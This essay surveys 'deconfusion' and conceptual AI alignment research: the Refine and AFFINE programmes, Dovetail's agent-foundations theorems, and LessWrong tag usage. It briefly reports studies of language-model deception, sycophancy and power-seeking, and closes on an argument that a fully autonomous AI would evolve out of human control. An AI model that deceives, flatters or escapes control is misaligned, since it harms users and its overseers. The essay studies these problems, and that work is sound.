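- Many people have the wrong idea of what the work requires. Shimi thought that a few key ideas mattered more than knowing the whole literature, and that much good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics and philosophy.
- Someone who starts alone gets almost no feedback, so it is hard to stay motivated or to know whether the work is relevant.

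Shimi modelled Refine on startup incubators. Participants would develop their own ideas, and he would act as a "generalist mentor", someone who can see the value and the faults in almost any approach. His first criterion for choosing participants was that they be "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for people who keep finding new ways to attack a problem. Access to unusual ideas came second and understanding of alignment third. He added in his call for applicants that great conceptual researchers can work with confusion without hiding behind premature formalization, a mistake he had made himself with goal-directedness.

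He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a great deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Under his plan, they would spend the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people can gain knowledge about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant would come up with ideas and discuss the ideas' assumptions and limits with him. If a discussion suggested a way to improve an idea, the participant would keep working on it. Otherwise, they would write it up and start another.

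Shimi worried that constant judgment would discourage people, so he decided to evaluate them only during selection and after the programme. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Kosoy, agreed to look at work by at least some of the participants.

### None out of five

Shimi wanted Refine to produce new conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own, comparable to Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, published in November 2022, he judged that none of the five participants had met this goal. Two were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from existing approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

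He was happy with much else. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several established researchers told him the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem, though he also received negative feedback. The posts listed on the Forum's *Refine* page vary widely. Bricman wrote about tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones, Chin suggested treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem, and Gietelink Oldenziel contributed *All the posts I will never write*.

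Shimi thought the programme had missed its target because he had not pursued it hard enough. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, which were not going to reach linguists or sociologists. Most participants were strong in the traits independent research requires, such as generating ideas, learning from mistakes and living with uncertainty, but each needed to improve in at least one of them. For much of the teaching, Shimi commented on participants' ideas and discussed two of his own with them. He later thought he should have set explicit exercises, given a quick overview of the whole field and made people look for flaws in models of alignment from the start. Breaker has the task of finding flaws in the game Demski described that September, while Refine was under way.

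The teaching also conflicted with one of Refine's aims. Shimi wanted to protect newcomers from absorbing a single mentor's view of the problem, but they had only one mentor and spent much of their time on his ideas.

In a later forum thread, one commenter called it a bit harsh to judge Refine only by whether it had produced new directions. The commenter argued that even a perfectly run programme would rarely do so, and that the most common kind of success would be variations on existing approaches. Even if each participant had a 10% chance of developing a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With a 50% chance each, that would happen only 3% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence that Refine did not usually work, but it doesn't establish whether such a programme would work occasionally or never. Another commenter proposed the lower bar of whether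 established researchers thought the participants were well on their way to promising new directions. Both agreed that three months was too short.

Shimi had also come to doubt that training new researchers was the right target. He thought it left the hardest question, what people must do to solve alignment, to the next generation. That might be sensible if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he led a team at Conjecture that was studying why alignment is hard and how to deal with the difficulties, and he considered that a better use of his time. He planned no second group and left training to others, such as the organisers of MATS, with whom he had shared some of his ideas.

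Shimi did not use the word "deconfusion" when he announced, explained or assessed Refine. He wrote instead about "conceptual alignment research", the broader category in which he had placed deconfusion the year before. His aim had broadened too, because he was now looking for people who could start a new approach, and clarifying a concept was only one thing they might do in the process.

### A seminar that discouraged results

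*AFFINE a retrospective*, written by the organisers and published a month after the seminar, argues that alignment is not ready for normal science, Kuhn's term for research within a framework that a field has accepted. In the organisers' view, concepts such as mind and values are so inadequate that nobody has yet stated the core problems satisfactorily. But researchers get status and funding for legible results, and most training programmes want those results within months. The only predictable way to produce them so quickly is to accept a framing too early and work inside it. As a result, people who might have found better problem statements work on easier, less important problems.

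This resembles Shimi's warning about obsessive formalization, applied to a whole field. But it assumes that people can find a good framing without first doing serious work in a bad one. Shimi's idea of productive mistakes suggests they often can't, which is why he wanted Refine's participants to write up even the ideas they abandoned.

Thirty people attended the AFFINE seminar. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for about $180,000 to run it, which a private funder then provided. The organisers did not expect promising research from the seminar, or even from the 11-month fellowship they hoped would follow. They said it would be a disappointing failure if they did not produce promising people with a deep understanding of alignment, but they did not explain how they would measure that understanding.

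Several researchers who commented on the proposal thought existing programmes neglected the core problems. Lucius Bushnaq, later one of AFFINE's mentors, often had the impression that MATS graduates had not even heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Richard Ngo was also enthusiastic but disliked parts of the plan. He thought selecting for team fit was a poor way to find great scientists, and that dwelling on the difficulty of alignment would not help anyone think of promising directions. He wanted participants to leave with a sense of why the problem is interesting. An organiser known as plex replied that they wanted to exclude only people who would block good conversation, and did not plan to persuade anyone that the problem was hard.

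Johannes C. Mayer made the more basic objection that the organisers had no model of how people become good at alignment research. He wrote that to make progress, people must notice their confusions and keep thinking until they reach some clarity, even when there is no obvious next step. When he tried to teach this, his students escaped into easier work, such as learning linear algebra, which may be difficult but has a clear path. Mayer was describing much the same skill as deconfusion, though he didn't use the word.

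Bagiński replied that the organisers knew about these difficulties. Participants would first learn as much as possible about the problem, including which lines of thought predictably fail. The most promising could then acquire the research skills during the fellowship, though he did not expect most people to succeed. After the seminar, the organisers still listed a longer fellowship among their plans, so AFFINE provides little evidence so far about whether people can learn the skill Mayer described.

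At the seminar, the organisers relied on participants to teach each other. They built an app where people could offer to explain a topic, because they thought teaching forces people to reorganise what they know and because there are few good mentors. They also told participants that nobody would judge them by their output.

The participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. They had some reason to be suspicious, since the call for applications had said that about ten of the most promising people would continue to the fellowship if funding allowed. According to one participant, the organisers held a mandatory meeting halfway through and told everyone to stop, because participants were concentrating far too much on legible output. The organisers eventually told people what they wanted, which was ambitious theoretical work that nobody could expect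 to get far with in a month.

Demski and Linsefors, a former Refine participant, were among AFFINE's mentors, and the organisers plan to run workshops on Builder/Breaker at future seminars. But the retrospective, like Refine's documents, does not contain the word "deconfusion". The organisers called their subject "frame-finding", and in a later funding application AFFINE described the research it wanted to encourage as "confusion-aware".

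### What the ratings can't show

A month after the seminar, participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem. They rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 people they had met there.

These are good results for an event, and the contacts may be valuable. But the results don't show that anyone became better at finding problem statements. A participant who left with a persuasive but mistaken model of alignment could rate the effect on their thinking as highly as one who left with a better model. One month is also too soon to measure a long-term effect, and participants were not compared with similar people who spent the month elsewhere.

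Participants can rate a programme highly even if it falls short of its intended result. All five Refine participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, yet Shimi scored it zero out of five. AFFINE's organisers also put little weight on their own figures. They thought the best measure of success would be how freely participants had come to think without worrying about output. They said they couldn't measure this but believed they had achieved it, citing the number of whiteboards that people had filled and refilled.

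### Can AI find the right question?

Another reason the organisers gave for teaching people to find questions was that AI systems are improving fastest at well-specified problems whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and technical mathematics. They argued that as AI takes over more of that work, progress in alignment will depend increasingly on people who can tell which questions to ask. Two studies from August 2026 bear on this argument.

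Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten well-specified problems. Each was a known failure of language models, such as deception or sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model and tested them on several benchmarks. On each benchmark, they were trying to increase

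share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a method raises a model's honesty score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing only part of the problem.

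The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

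Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is some evidence against the view that human guidance will remain essential. Left alone, the agents tended to follow the existing literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy were of one type. But when agents had to satisfy an AI judge of novelty, the novelty score of the winning method for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The new method did worse in a simulated audit, although a similarly novel method for power-seeking did much better.

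All of this happened after people had chosen the problems. "Deception", for instance, meant stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false, and benchmarks already existed to measure it. Someone had to turn a vague worry into that definition, and the experiment did not test whether an AI system could have done so. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark, and that their results may not extend to open-ended research. Their study therefore supports the claim that AI is good at well-specified problems, but not the claim that it is bad at finding new ones.

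Baig, Joren and Benton came closer to testing that in *TASTE* (2026). They asked ten safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. On the final set of 92 pairs, they estimated that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model barely did better than chance. Other models that led on general tests of AI agents, such as Claude Opus 5, did no better than guessing.

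The errors are more informative than the overall score. The researchers had written instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models saw the same instructions, but often judged by this anyway when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs. AFFINE's organisers would expect this, since the models were judging proposals within the given question instead of asking whether the research was worth doing. But 18 pairs is a very small sample, and the fault may not last, since deleting a line from the prompt reduces it.

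*TASTE* also tests something easier than what AFFINE tried to teach. The models had to compare finished proposals for experiments, not notice that an important question was missing. They were also judged by how well they agreed with people, who may be wrong. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that either the humans or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before discussing them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) offered benchmarks closer to AFFINE's subject, because they test the kind of argument used in philosophy, where experiments can't practically check the answer.

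*TASTE* found that, before any discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. If Refine's five outside evaluators disagreed as often, their opinions would have been weak evidence about the participants. But agreement rose to 68% when pairs of researchers discussed their differences, revised their scores and kept only the judgments they felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as misreading the text, while others came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what matters.

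Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, suggested that AFFINE give full credit to people who present a basic question and explain why the obvious answers don't satisfy them. To find out whether participants are learning anything, future organisers could have pairs of researchers score such presentations from the beginning and end of a seminar, without telling them when each was given. AFFINE's organisers have scheduled their next seminar for January 2027.

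## Altair's agenda and the Dovetail group

Refine and AFFINE taught something close to deconfusion without using the word, but Alex Altair used it to describe nearly everything he did. Altair, a former MIRI fellow, began independent research in early 2022. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (June 2023), he called deconfusing himself the "sole guiding principle behind my research choices". He later founded Dovetail, a small research group outside MIRI that works on the same questions and has begun to publish theorems.

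Altair wanted a mathematical account of what an agent is, so that people could work out how agents behave and how to build safe ones. He compared this to the way Newton's laws let people answer questions about moving objects. He thought that one more person would do more good by slowing AI development than by studying agent foundations, but theory was what he was best at. His main questions were these:

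- What exactly do people mean by optimization, and can one definition handle all the important examples?
- How can an observer measure how much optimization is happening in a system, or what the system is optimizing for?
- Can a powerful optimizer be limited to one domain, so that it has no effect elsewhere?
- Does a process that succeeds in many different worlds have to build a model of the world it is in?
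- How can people tell whether a trained AI system is, or contains, an optimizer or an agent?

For each concept, Altair planned to clear up his own confusion, explain the concept to others, define it formally, test the definition on examples and prove theorems about it. His examples included a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, a gas at equilibrium, evolution, humans and the universe. He also treated explanation as a check on himself, because if he could never convince other people that he understood something, he might be wrong even though he no longer felt confused.

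Altair refused to give time estimates but offered a PhD as a comparison. By the end of his third year he should have something he could write up as a paper, and by the end of his sixth he hoped for a substantial body of results, even if negative. This was a loose standard, but few people who used the word "deconfusion" had set themselves any deadline.

### Optimization in bits

Altair thought agents would be easier to define if researchers first agreed on a framework for optimization. He proposed one in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, which he posted unfinished because he had already spent too long on it. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* had described optimizing systems as basins. For example, a ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, so the system goes from a large set of possible states to a small one. Altair instead ranked all the states from best to worst,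 and Dovetail calls a system an optimizing system if its state moves up such a ranking.

The ranking makes it possible to measure optimization in bits. If every state is equally likely beforehand, then

bits of a state = log₂(total number of states / number of states at least as good).

Suppose a room has 1,024 possible arrangements and its owner ranks them by tidiness. The room starts in the 512th best arrangement, which is worth log₂(1,024/512) = 1 bit. A robot then puts it into the 4th best, which is worth log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits. The room has gained 7 bits, because only 1/128 as many arrangements are now at least as good as the current one. If the robot took 14 minutes, its optimization power was half a bit per minute.

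The measure depends only on the order of the states. Moving from the worst arrangement to the 512th gains 1 bit, and so does moving from the second best to the best, even if the room is on fire in the worst arrangement and the two best differ by one sock. Altair deliberately left out how bad each state is, since researchers can add a scale of value without changing the ranking. They would probably need one to compare AI accidents, where the size of the damage matters.

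This framework separates optimization from agency. A ball rolling into a valley counts as an optimizing system if the ranking favors lower positions, but it isn't trying to get anywhere. An agent is a special and more dangerous kind of optimizing process. The framework shares a weakness with utility functions, which can be made to fit even Shah's twitching robot. Altair pointed out in the comments on the draft that any system looks like a strong optimizer if someone chooses the ranking to match whatever it did. Altair considered this problem important but already solved, and discussed it in another draft.

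### How would anyone know it was working?

One commenter on the agenda had an intuition that agent foundations was important but asked Altair what his feedback loops were. The commenter wanted to know how anyone could tell whether the research was making real progress, and whether Altair could find out sooner than in a few years.

Another commenter replied that demanding fast feedback can harm new research, and gave the example of Einstein, who noticed something strange about light at 16 and had nothing to publish about it for ten years. The commenter wrote that deconfusion work is odd in this way, and that pressure to be quick and legible pushes people towards questions that are merely easy to study. The first commenter accepted the risk but thought researchers could deliberately practise the judgment involved, and wanted them at least to try. The example of Einstein doesn't help much in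 deciding whether to continue a project, because he turned out to be right, and many other people have presumably spent ten years on an intuition that led nowhere.

Someone else asked why Altair did not study current neural networks if he wanted to know what AI agents will be like. Altair did not expect future systems to be completely different. He answered that people had worked out the arguments for AI risk before neural networks were obviously useful, so the danger does not come from anything particular to them. In his view, the intuitions behind those arguments are good enough to show that the danger is real, but not to show how to build a safe system. He wanted to formalize the intuitions first and then look for versions of existing systems with the right properties. He admitted that this was a very long feedback loop, and said he regularly checked that his ideas could still apply to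 machine learning in principle.

A more sceptical commenter thought interest in optimization had peaked around 2019 and 2020 because the concept had not proved useful. A language model can be described as an optimizer during training, when learning from examples in a prompt and when interacting with its surroundings, but little follows from these descriptions. The commenter also argued that intelligent systems are so complex that many theories will fit them partly and none completely. If so, a theorist could produce a correct definition of optimization and still fail to persuade an AI developer to use it.

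### Dovetail and its wiki

Altair led a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and then advertised a paid fellowship in September 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $60,000. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), he wrote that 14 people had applied and four had become fellows, working about 1,000 hours between them. They published explanations of existing theorems, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. They wrote no papers because Altair did not think they had anything to put in one yet. Among the evidence against his own ability, he listed that "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result," which put him behind the standard he had set in 2023.

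A grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, allowed Dovetail (2025) to advertise for a group of roughly four to six people, led by Altair and Alfred Harwood. It was still recruiting in April 2026, when the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) posted the group's advertisement for a ten-week fellowship.

Dovetail's *Our research agenda* describes the group's broad direction as helping to "deconfuse researchers about AI" and to form a paradigm for agent foundations. The group is betting that many arguments about extinction risk can be turned into theorems, and that general features of an AI system's architecture largely determine whether it is safe. It acknowledges that its problems have no well-defined criteria for success. It aims to find definitions that people generally agree capture the relevant properties, and methods that solve the relevant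 problems. Agreement is a weak test by itself, since a small community can agree on a poor definition.

Altair said in *About this wiki* that he was writing the group's wiki alone. In its *Deconfusion* entry, he wrote that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but that the work "hasn't succeeded yet" because they are still very confused about how to think about it. He noted that people often contrast deconfusion with research towards practical application. Researchers in agent foundations tend to believe that robust applications will need deeper deconfusion first.

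Shimi wanted researchers to start from an application, but in the wiki entry the application comes later. Altair's practice was in between, because he kept a list of problems to direct his theorizing and wrote that a theory should solve problems. Some of these problems could rule out a bad definition. For example, if a definition of optimization gives no way to describe a system whose effects stay within one domain, it wouldn't help anyone build such a system. But the list also included "What exactly do we mean by optimization?", which doesn't specify a use for the definition.

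### Neither mathematics nor science

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Altair explained why he ran no experiments. Scientists usually begin with an observation and look for a theory that explains it. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, which need not describe anything real. Agent foundations researchers want to understand something in the real world, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical, and they are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

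Altair did not expect experiments to help him, because powerful agents do not exist yet and making one to study would be too dangerous. He also thought that people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms that developers use, and need to work out what follows from them. Chemists needed experiments to discover the structure of matter, because everyday experience is compatible with too many theories, but Altair believed that decades of living among agents had given him enough information about agency. His model was the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

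A self-described outsider to AI safety replied with a comment longer than the essay. The commenter appreciated the attempt but found it deeply unsatisfying, as they had found nearly every LessWrong post that tried to explain agent foundations. They made several objections:

- Experiments show whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. People remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did.
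- Researchers already have humans and somewhat agentic AI models to test their theories on. If a theory of agency has nothing to say about either, there is little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems.
- Altair does lack an important piece of information, which is how far the systems people want to align really behave like agents. Humans do in some ways and not in others.
- Computation may be unusual in having such a neat formal theory. Altair was assuming that agency would be similar.

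Another commenter defended the method by listing concepts that people had reached largely by thinking, including Galileo's relativity and Claude Shannon's information theory. They added that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic answered that those theories succeeded because scientists later checked them against observations and threw out bad theories.

Altair said the critic had exaggerated his position. He had not used "experiments" to mean all contact with reality, and he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched the world. When he had a theory that made strong claims, he would look for concrete ways to apply it. "But I don't even have one yet", he wrote, so there was nothing to check. After more than three years, he would not be surprised if finding one took a few more.

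This reply removes much of the disagreement about principle, since both sides accept that a theory of agency must eventually be tested against evidence. They still disagree about what to do until then. The critic's point about existing systems is strong here, because a half-finished definition can be tried on a language model even if it isn't ready to predict anything about superintelligence. One commenter had already done something similar, using a theory of ideal prediction to predict that language models would forecast data from randomly chosen programs reasonably well without extra training. The results of an experiment apparently supported this, though the commenter admitted that the connection with the theory was loose.

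The example of Turing is also of limited help. A commenter who had read Andrew Hodges's biography recalled that Turing devised his theory to answer a question in pure mathematics, and that it was used to build computers only later. Altair said he was not very confident of his own version of the history. If the commenter is right, Turing's work still shows that someone can understand computation without experiments, but not that people can do so deliberately to meet an engineering need.

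### A demand for results from within

Supporters of theoretical research were making similar complaints. In December 2024, Wentworth published a postmortem on the alignment field that dismissed most of its work but praised ILIAD, a conference for mathematical approaches to alignment. One of ILIAD's organisers was flattered but uneasy. The organiser thought that theory was neglected and possibly crucial, but that it might come too late or fail, and that blanket dismissals of mainstream research were silly. The organiser valued work on AI debate and on the internal features of neural networks, and thought that even frightening demonstrations of AI behaviour probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays did. The organiser also worried that contempt for the mainstream was hardening in parts of the rationalist community, the group around LessWrong from which much of this research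 comes.

The organiser shared a comment from another researcher, who argued that people who reject the mainstream approach have to show that they can do better. Making an idea work in a concrete experiment or model persuades others and protects the theorist from self-deception. Otherwise, theorists risk becoming permanent outsiders who talk about interesting things but make no progress.

Some replied that an additional researcher is worth more in theoretical work, because so few people do it. Another was confident that most alignment researchers don't understand the main obstacles, judging by what they choose to work on. That may be a good reason to criticise particular projects, but it doesn't answer the demand for results.

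Altair wrote in his 2025 essay that other areas of AI safety can usefully experiment on existing models, and that the field needs many people doing different jobs, so the charge of contempt does not fit him well. The demand for results did apply to him directly, and Dovetail began to meet it in 2026.

### What the group has proved

Most of Dovetail's results concern whether success requires a model of the world, one of the questions in Altair's 2023 agenda. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the Good Regulator Theorem, usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People still dispute whether the proof shows this. According to *Our Writings*, Dovetail's list of its work, the group's members proved a version for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge of its environment and tries to make an outcome as predictable as possible.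 This helps with confusion about whether the theorem still holds when the regulator cannot see everything.

Researchers outside the group had produced a stronger result. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that anyone can extract an approximate model of the environment from an agent that performs nearly optimally on a wide enough range of goals. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. An observer lets the agent choose between the goal of opening the door at least k times in 100 attempts and the goal of opening it fewer than k times. A capable agent will choose the first goal if k is 60 and the second if k is 80. By finding the value of k at which the agent switches, the observer can estimate the probability without seeing the door.

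That proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Santiago Cifuentes, a Dovetail fellow, removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). He also showed that somewhat less general agents must contain a world model. His result means that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomizing its actions. The paper has had at least a little attention outside alignment research, since *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate environments for AI agents, cites it.

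Harwood, Altair and Jose Faustino asked how much an agent must know if it has only one goal. They posted their answer in February 2026 as *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, and revised it in July under a new title. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, considered an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. They proved that learning which policy is optimal gives an observer who starts with no knowledge of the environment exactly

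n × log₂ m bits

of information about it.

For example, a mouse moves between three rooms and can press a red or a blue button in each. The buttons affect which room it enters next, and some rooms have more cheese than others. A policy picks one button for each room, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. An observer who knows nothing about the buttons has no reason to expect one policy to be better than another. Learning which policy is best rules out seven-eighths of the possible environments, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information.

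The proof depends on showing that each policy is best in an equal share of environments. In any environment where red is the best choice in the first room, swapping what the two buttons do there makes blue the best choice. This swap pairs every environment that favours one policy with an environment that favours the other, so the two sets are the same size. Ties require an exact coincidence among the probabilities and are rare enough to ignore. The answer is the same for any reward that depends on the state and is not equal everywhere, whether the agent cares about a fixed period, the long-run average or mainly the near future.

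This removes a confusion about what "having a world model" requires. A complete description of the mouse's environment requires 12 independent probabilities, each with infinitely many possible values. The 3 bits show which button is better in each room, but not how likely that button is to work. An agent with one goal can therefore succeed perfectly with little information about its world.

Harwood and colleagues made no claim about how the agent stores this information. A list with one button for each room contains exactly 3 bits, and few people would call it a model. The theorem covers only agents that are optimal, have no memory, never act at random and see the whole state of the environment. Real AI systems usually don't meet these conditions, and the researchers listed all four for further work.

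Winter Cross, another fellow, studied the huge lookup table, which researchers often use as an example of something that could behave like an agent without being built like one. In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Cross considered environments that keep growing and added up a policy's chances of success over every starting point and goal. Suppose a warehouse robot has a table that covers 1,000 combinations of starting point and goal, and turns left in all other cases. However large the warehouse becomes, the robot can achieve at most 1,000 more successes than one that always turns left.

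A policy whose successes grow faster than those of every single-action policy therefore cannot be a lookup table. Cross modelled policies as machines with a finite number of internal states, and proved that a machine meeting this condition must contain at least two separate loops that lead to different actions. The loops let the machine treat infinitely many situations alike because those situations share some pattern. This shows that behaviour alone can sometimes reveal something about internal structure, which had been unclear. Cross added that a policy would need to do much more than recognise patterns before people would call it an agent.

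Dovetail's members have also found new difficulties in other people's definitions. Robert Adragna, a fellow who studied Wentworth's natural latents, noticed that a collection of dogs may contain a great many natural latents, because every group of dogs within it has something in common. Ten dogs can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and Adragna wanted to know what background assumptions would be needed to pick out the concept that people actually use.

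## How widely the label was applied

Altair used "deconfusion" for a whole research programme, but other people applied the word to single posts and arguments on many subjects. LessWrong groups some of these posts under a tag. According to the Alignment Forum's version of *Deconfusion*, Demski wrote the tag's description in March 2021. He gave the word a narrow sense (a specific branch of AI alignment research that MIRI discussed in 2018) and a broad sense that applies to any domain. He quoted Soares's definition, which fits the broad sense, but did not explain how the branch differs from other alignment research. LessWrong still had the same wording in October 2026.

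### Thirty-six posts

In June 2026, *Deconfusion* listed 36 posts:

| Year | Posts | Main contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | |
| 2019 | 1 | |
| 2020 | 3 | |
| 2021 | 13 | Shimi (8) |
| 2022 | 6 | |
| 2023 | 7 | |
| 2024 | 0 | |
| 2025 | 5 | Remmelt (4) |
| 2026, to June | 0 | |

The peak in 2021 is mostly due to Shimi, who published all eight of his posts between 13 June and 14 August. Without them, 2021 would have five posts, fewer than either of the next two years. Four of the five posts from 2025 are by the LessWrong user Remmelt and discuss evolution and the control of AI. Together, Shimi and Remmelt wrote a third of the posts on the list.

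These figures are a poor measure of how much deconfusion people were doing, or even of how often they used the word. Nothing from 2024 has the tag, although Turner discussed deconfusion by name that year in *Dreams of AI alignment*. The list also omits the posts by Leong, Worley and Gao with "deconfusing" in their titles. Only nine of the 36 titles on the list contain "deconfusion" or "deconfusing".

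Other posts were given the label because someone thought they fitted. They include "Simulators", an essay by janus about how to understand language models, and "The Point of Trade", Yudkowsky's post about economics. Both try to clear up a confusion, so they fit the broad sense of the term, but so would much of what is posted on a site about reasoning.

Readers seem to have agreed on very few of the choices about which posts to tag. Of the first 15 posts on the Alignment Forum's version of the page, 11 have what appears to be a relevance score of 1, which probably means that only one person had voted for the tag. Only Shimi's two essays on method and Demski's essay on Builder/Breaker score above 2. People therefore agreed much more about posts that discuss deconfusion than about which posts are examples of it.

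The word also did little to attract readers. None of the five highest-scoring tagged posts on LessWrong has it in the title. "Simulators" leads with 713 points, followed by Turner's essay on reward with 386 and Wentworth's "The Plan" with 264. Among the nine posts with the word in the title, Millidge's scored highest, with 137.

### Strategy

The earliest broad use came six weeks after Soares's post, in *Strategy is the Deconfusion of Action* (2019). In it, the LessWrong user ryan_b adapted Soares's definition to practical matters, proposing that strategy is what lets people act towards a given end without continually wasting effort by accident.

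The examples ryan_b used came from the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He relied on a paper by Jeffrey Meiser, who criticized the US Army's formula, in use since 1989, that strategy equals ends plus ways plus means. Meiser argued that in practice planners take the ends as given and match them to the available resources. When President Obama asked for at least three distinct options for Afghanistan in 2009, he got slight variations on one plan with different numbers of troops. Nobody knew how to use the troops, and ryan_b thought the military had not noticed that it was confused.

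He considered the planning for Iraq worse because the planners assumed there was nothing to be confused about, while early writers on AI risk had at least struggled with their subject. A classified briefing had predicted that most tribesmen would realise they were better off without Saddam Hussein, and that any die-hard supporters would not last long without help.

One of ryan_b's examples includes a measurement. General George Casey had two experts review how American units in Iraq were fighting, and one of them, Kalev Sepp, assessed the commander of every battalion, regiment and brigade. He concluded that 20% understood how to fight an insurgency, 60% were struggling, and 20% were uninterested and fighting a conventional war. Sepp could count the confused commanders because he had a standard for doing the job properly, which alignment researchers lack.

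The term "deconfusion" adds the useful habit of questioning whether one understands the problem. A planner can fill in ends, ways and means without doing this, and ryan_b wanted planners to begin by assuming that they don't understand it. But Meiser had already proposed a remedy without using the term. He defined a strategy as a theory of success, a causal explanation of how certain actions will bring about the desired result. This is more demanding than avoiding wasted effort, because a planner has to state how each step will cause the next, and events can show that one of those claims is false.

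The post drew four comments, none critical. One reader suggested a scale from "confused confusions" to "deconfused deconfusions". In another comment, ryan_b praised deconfusion because "it works no matter where you aim it". That breadth is a good reason to like the idea, but it also means readers learn very little about a piece of work from the label "deconfusion".

### Ethics

In November 2023, Roger Dearnaley applied the word to moral philosophy in *A Sense of Fairness: Deconfusing Ethics*, which covers how the people of a particular society can make reasoned design decisions between ethical systems, and what role aligned AI systems should then have in that society. The piece is the first part of his sequence *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*.

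Treating ethics as a design problem makes some questions easier. Suppose people can make digital copies of themselves. A society can reject a rule that gives every copy a vote, because anyone could then win an election by making enough copies. It can do so without settling whether each copy is a person with full rights, which philosophers could debate for a long time.

Dearnaley gives a special role to evolved organisms and to arguments from evolutionary psychology. In *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, a later addition to the sequence, he calls this entirely reasonable and even obvious, though he grants that many recent moral philosophers disagree.

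A critic objected to Dearnaley's treatment of which beings deserve moral consideration, arguing that the answer depends on a person's values, so any argument about it is itself a moral argument, however Dearnaley presents it. Dearnaley replied by recommending his post on deconfusing ethics. The critic has a point, because designers need some idea of what makes a society good before they can choose between designs, and people disagree about that too.

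Calling such work deconfusion can be misleading, because a philosopher who rejects the special role of evolution may understand Dearnaley's position perfectly well but have different values. Clearer concepts can show where they disagree but won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. Dearnaley wrote that he might be wrong or still confused, and that he hoped at least to restart the discussion.

### Evolution

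In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* (2025), Remmelt set out to clarify the two words in the title, how evolution works, whether an AI's goals can be stable, and whether people can control it. He argued that a fully autonomous AI would evolve until it caused human extinction, and that nobody could control it well enough to prevent this.

He defined evolution as a feedback loop in which code affects the world and those effects change the code. He defined a fully autonomous AI as a system of artificial hardware that keeps learning and can sustain itself without people or any other organic life. These definitions make clear that he wasn't talking about present-day chatbots.

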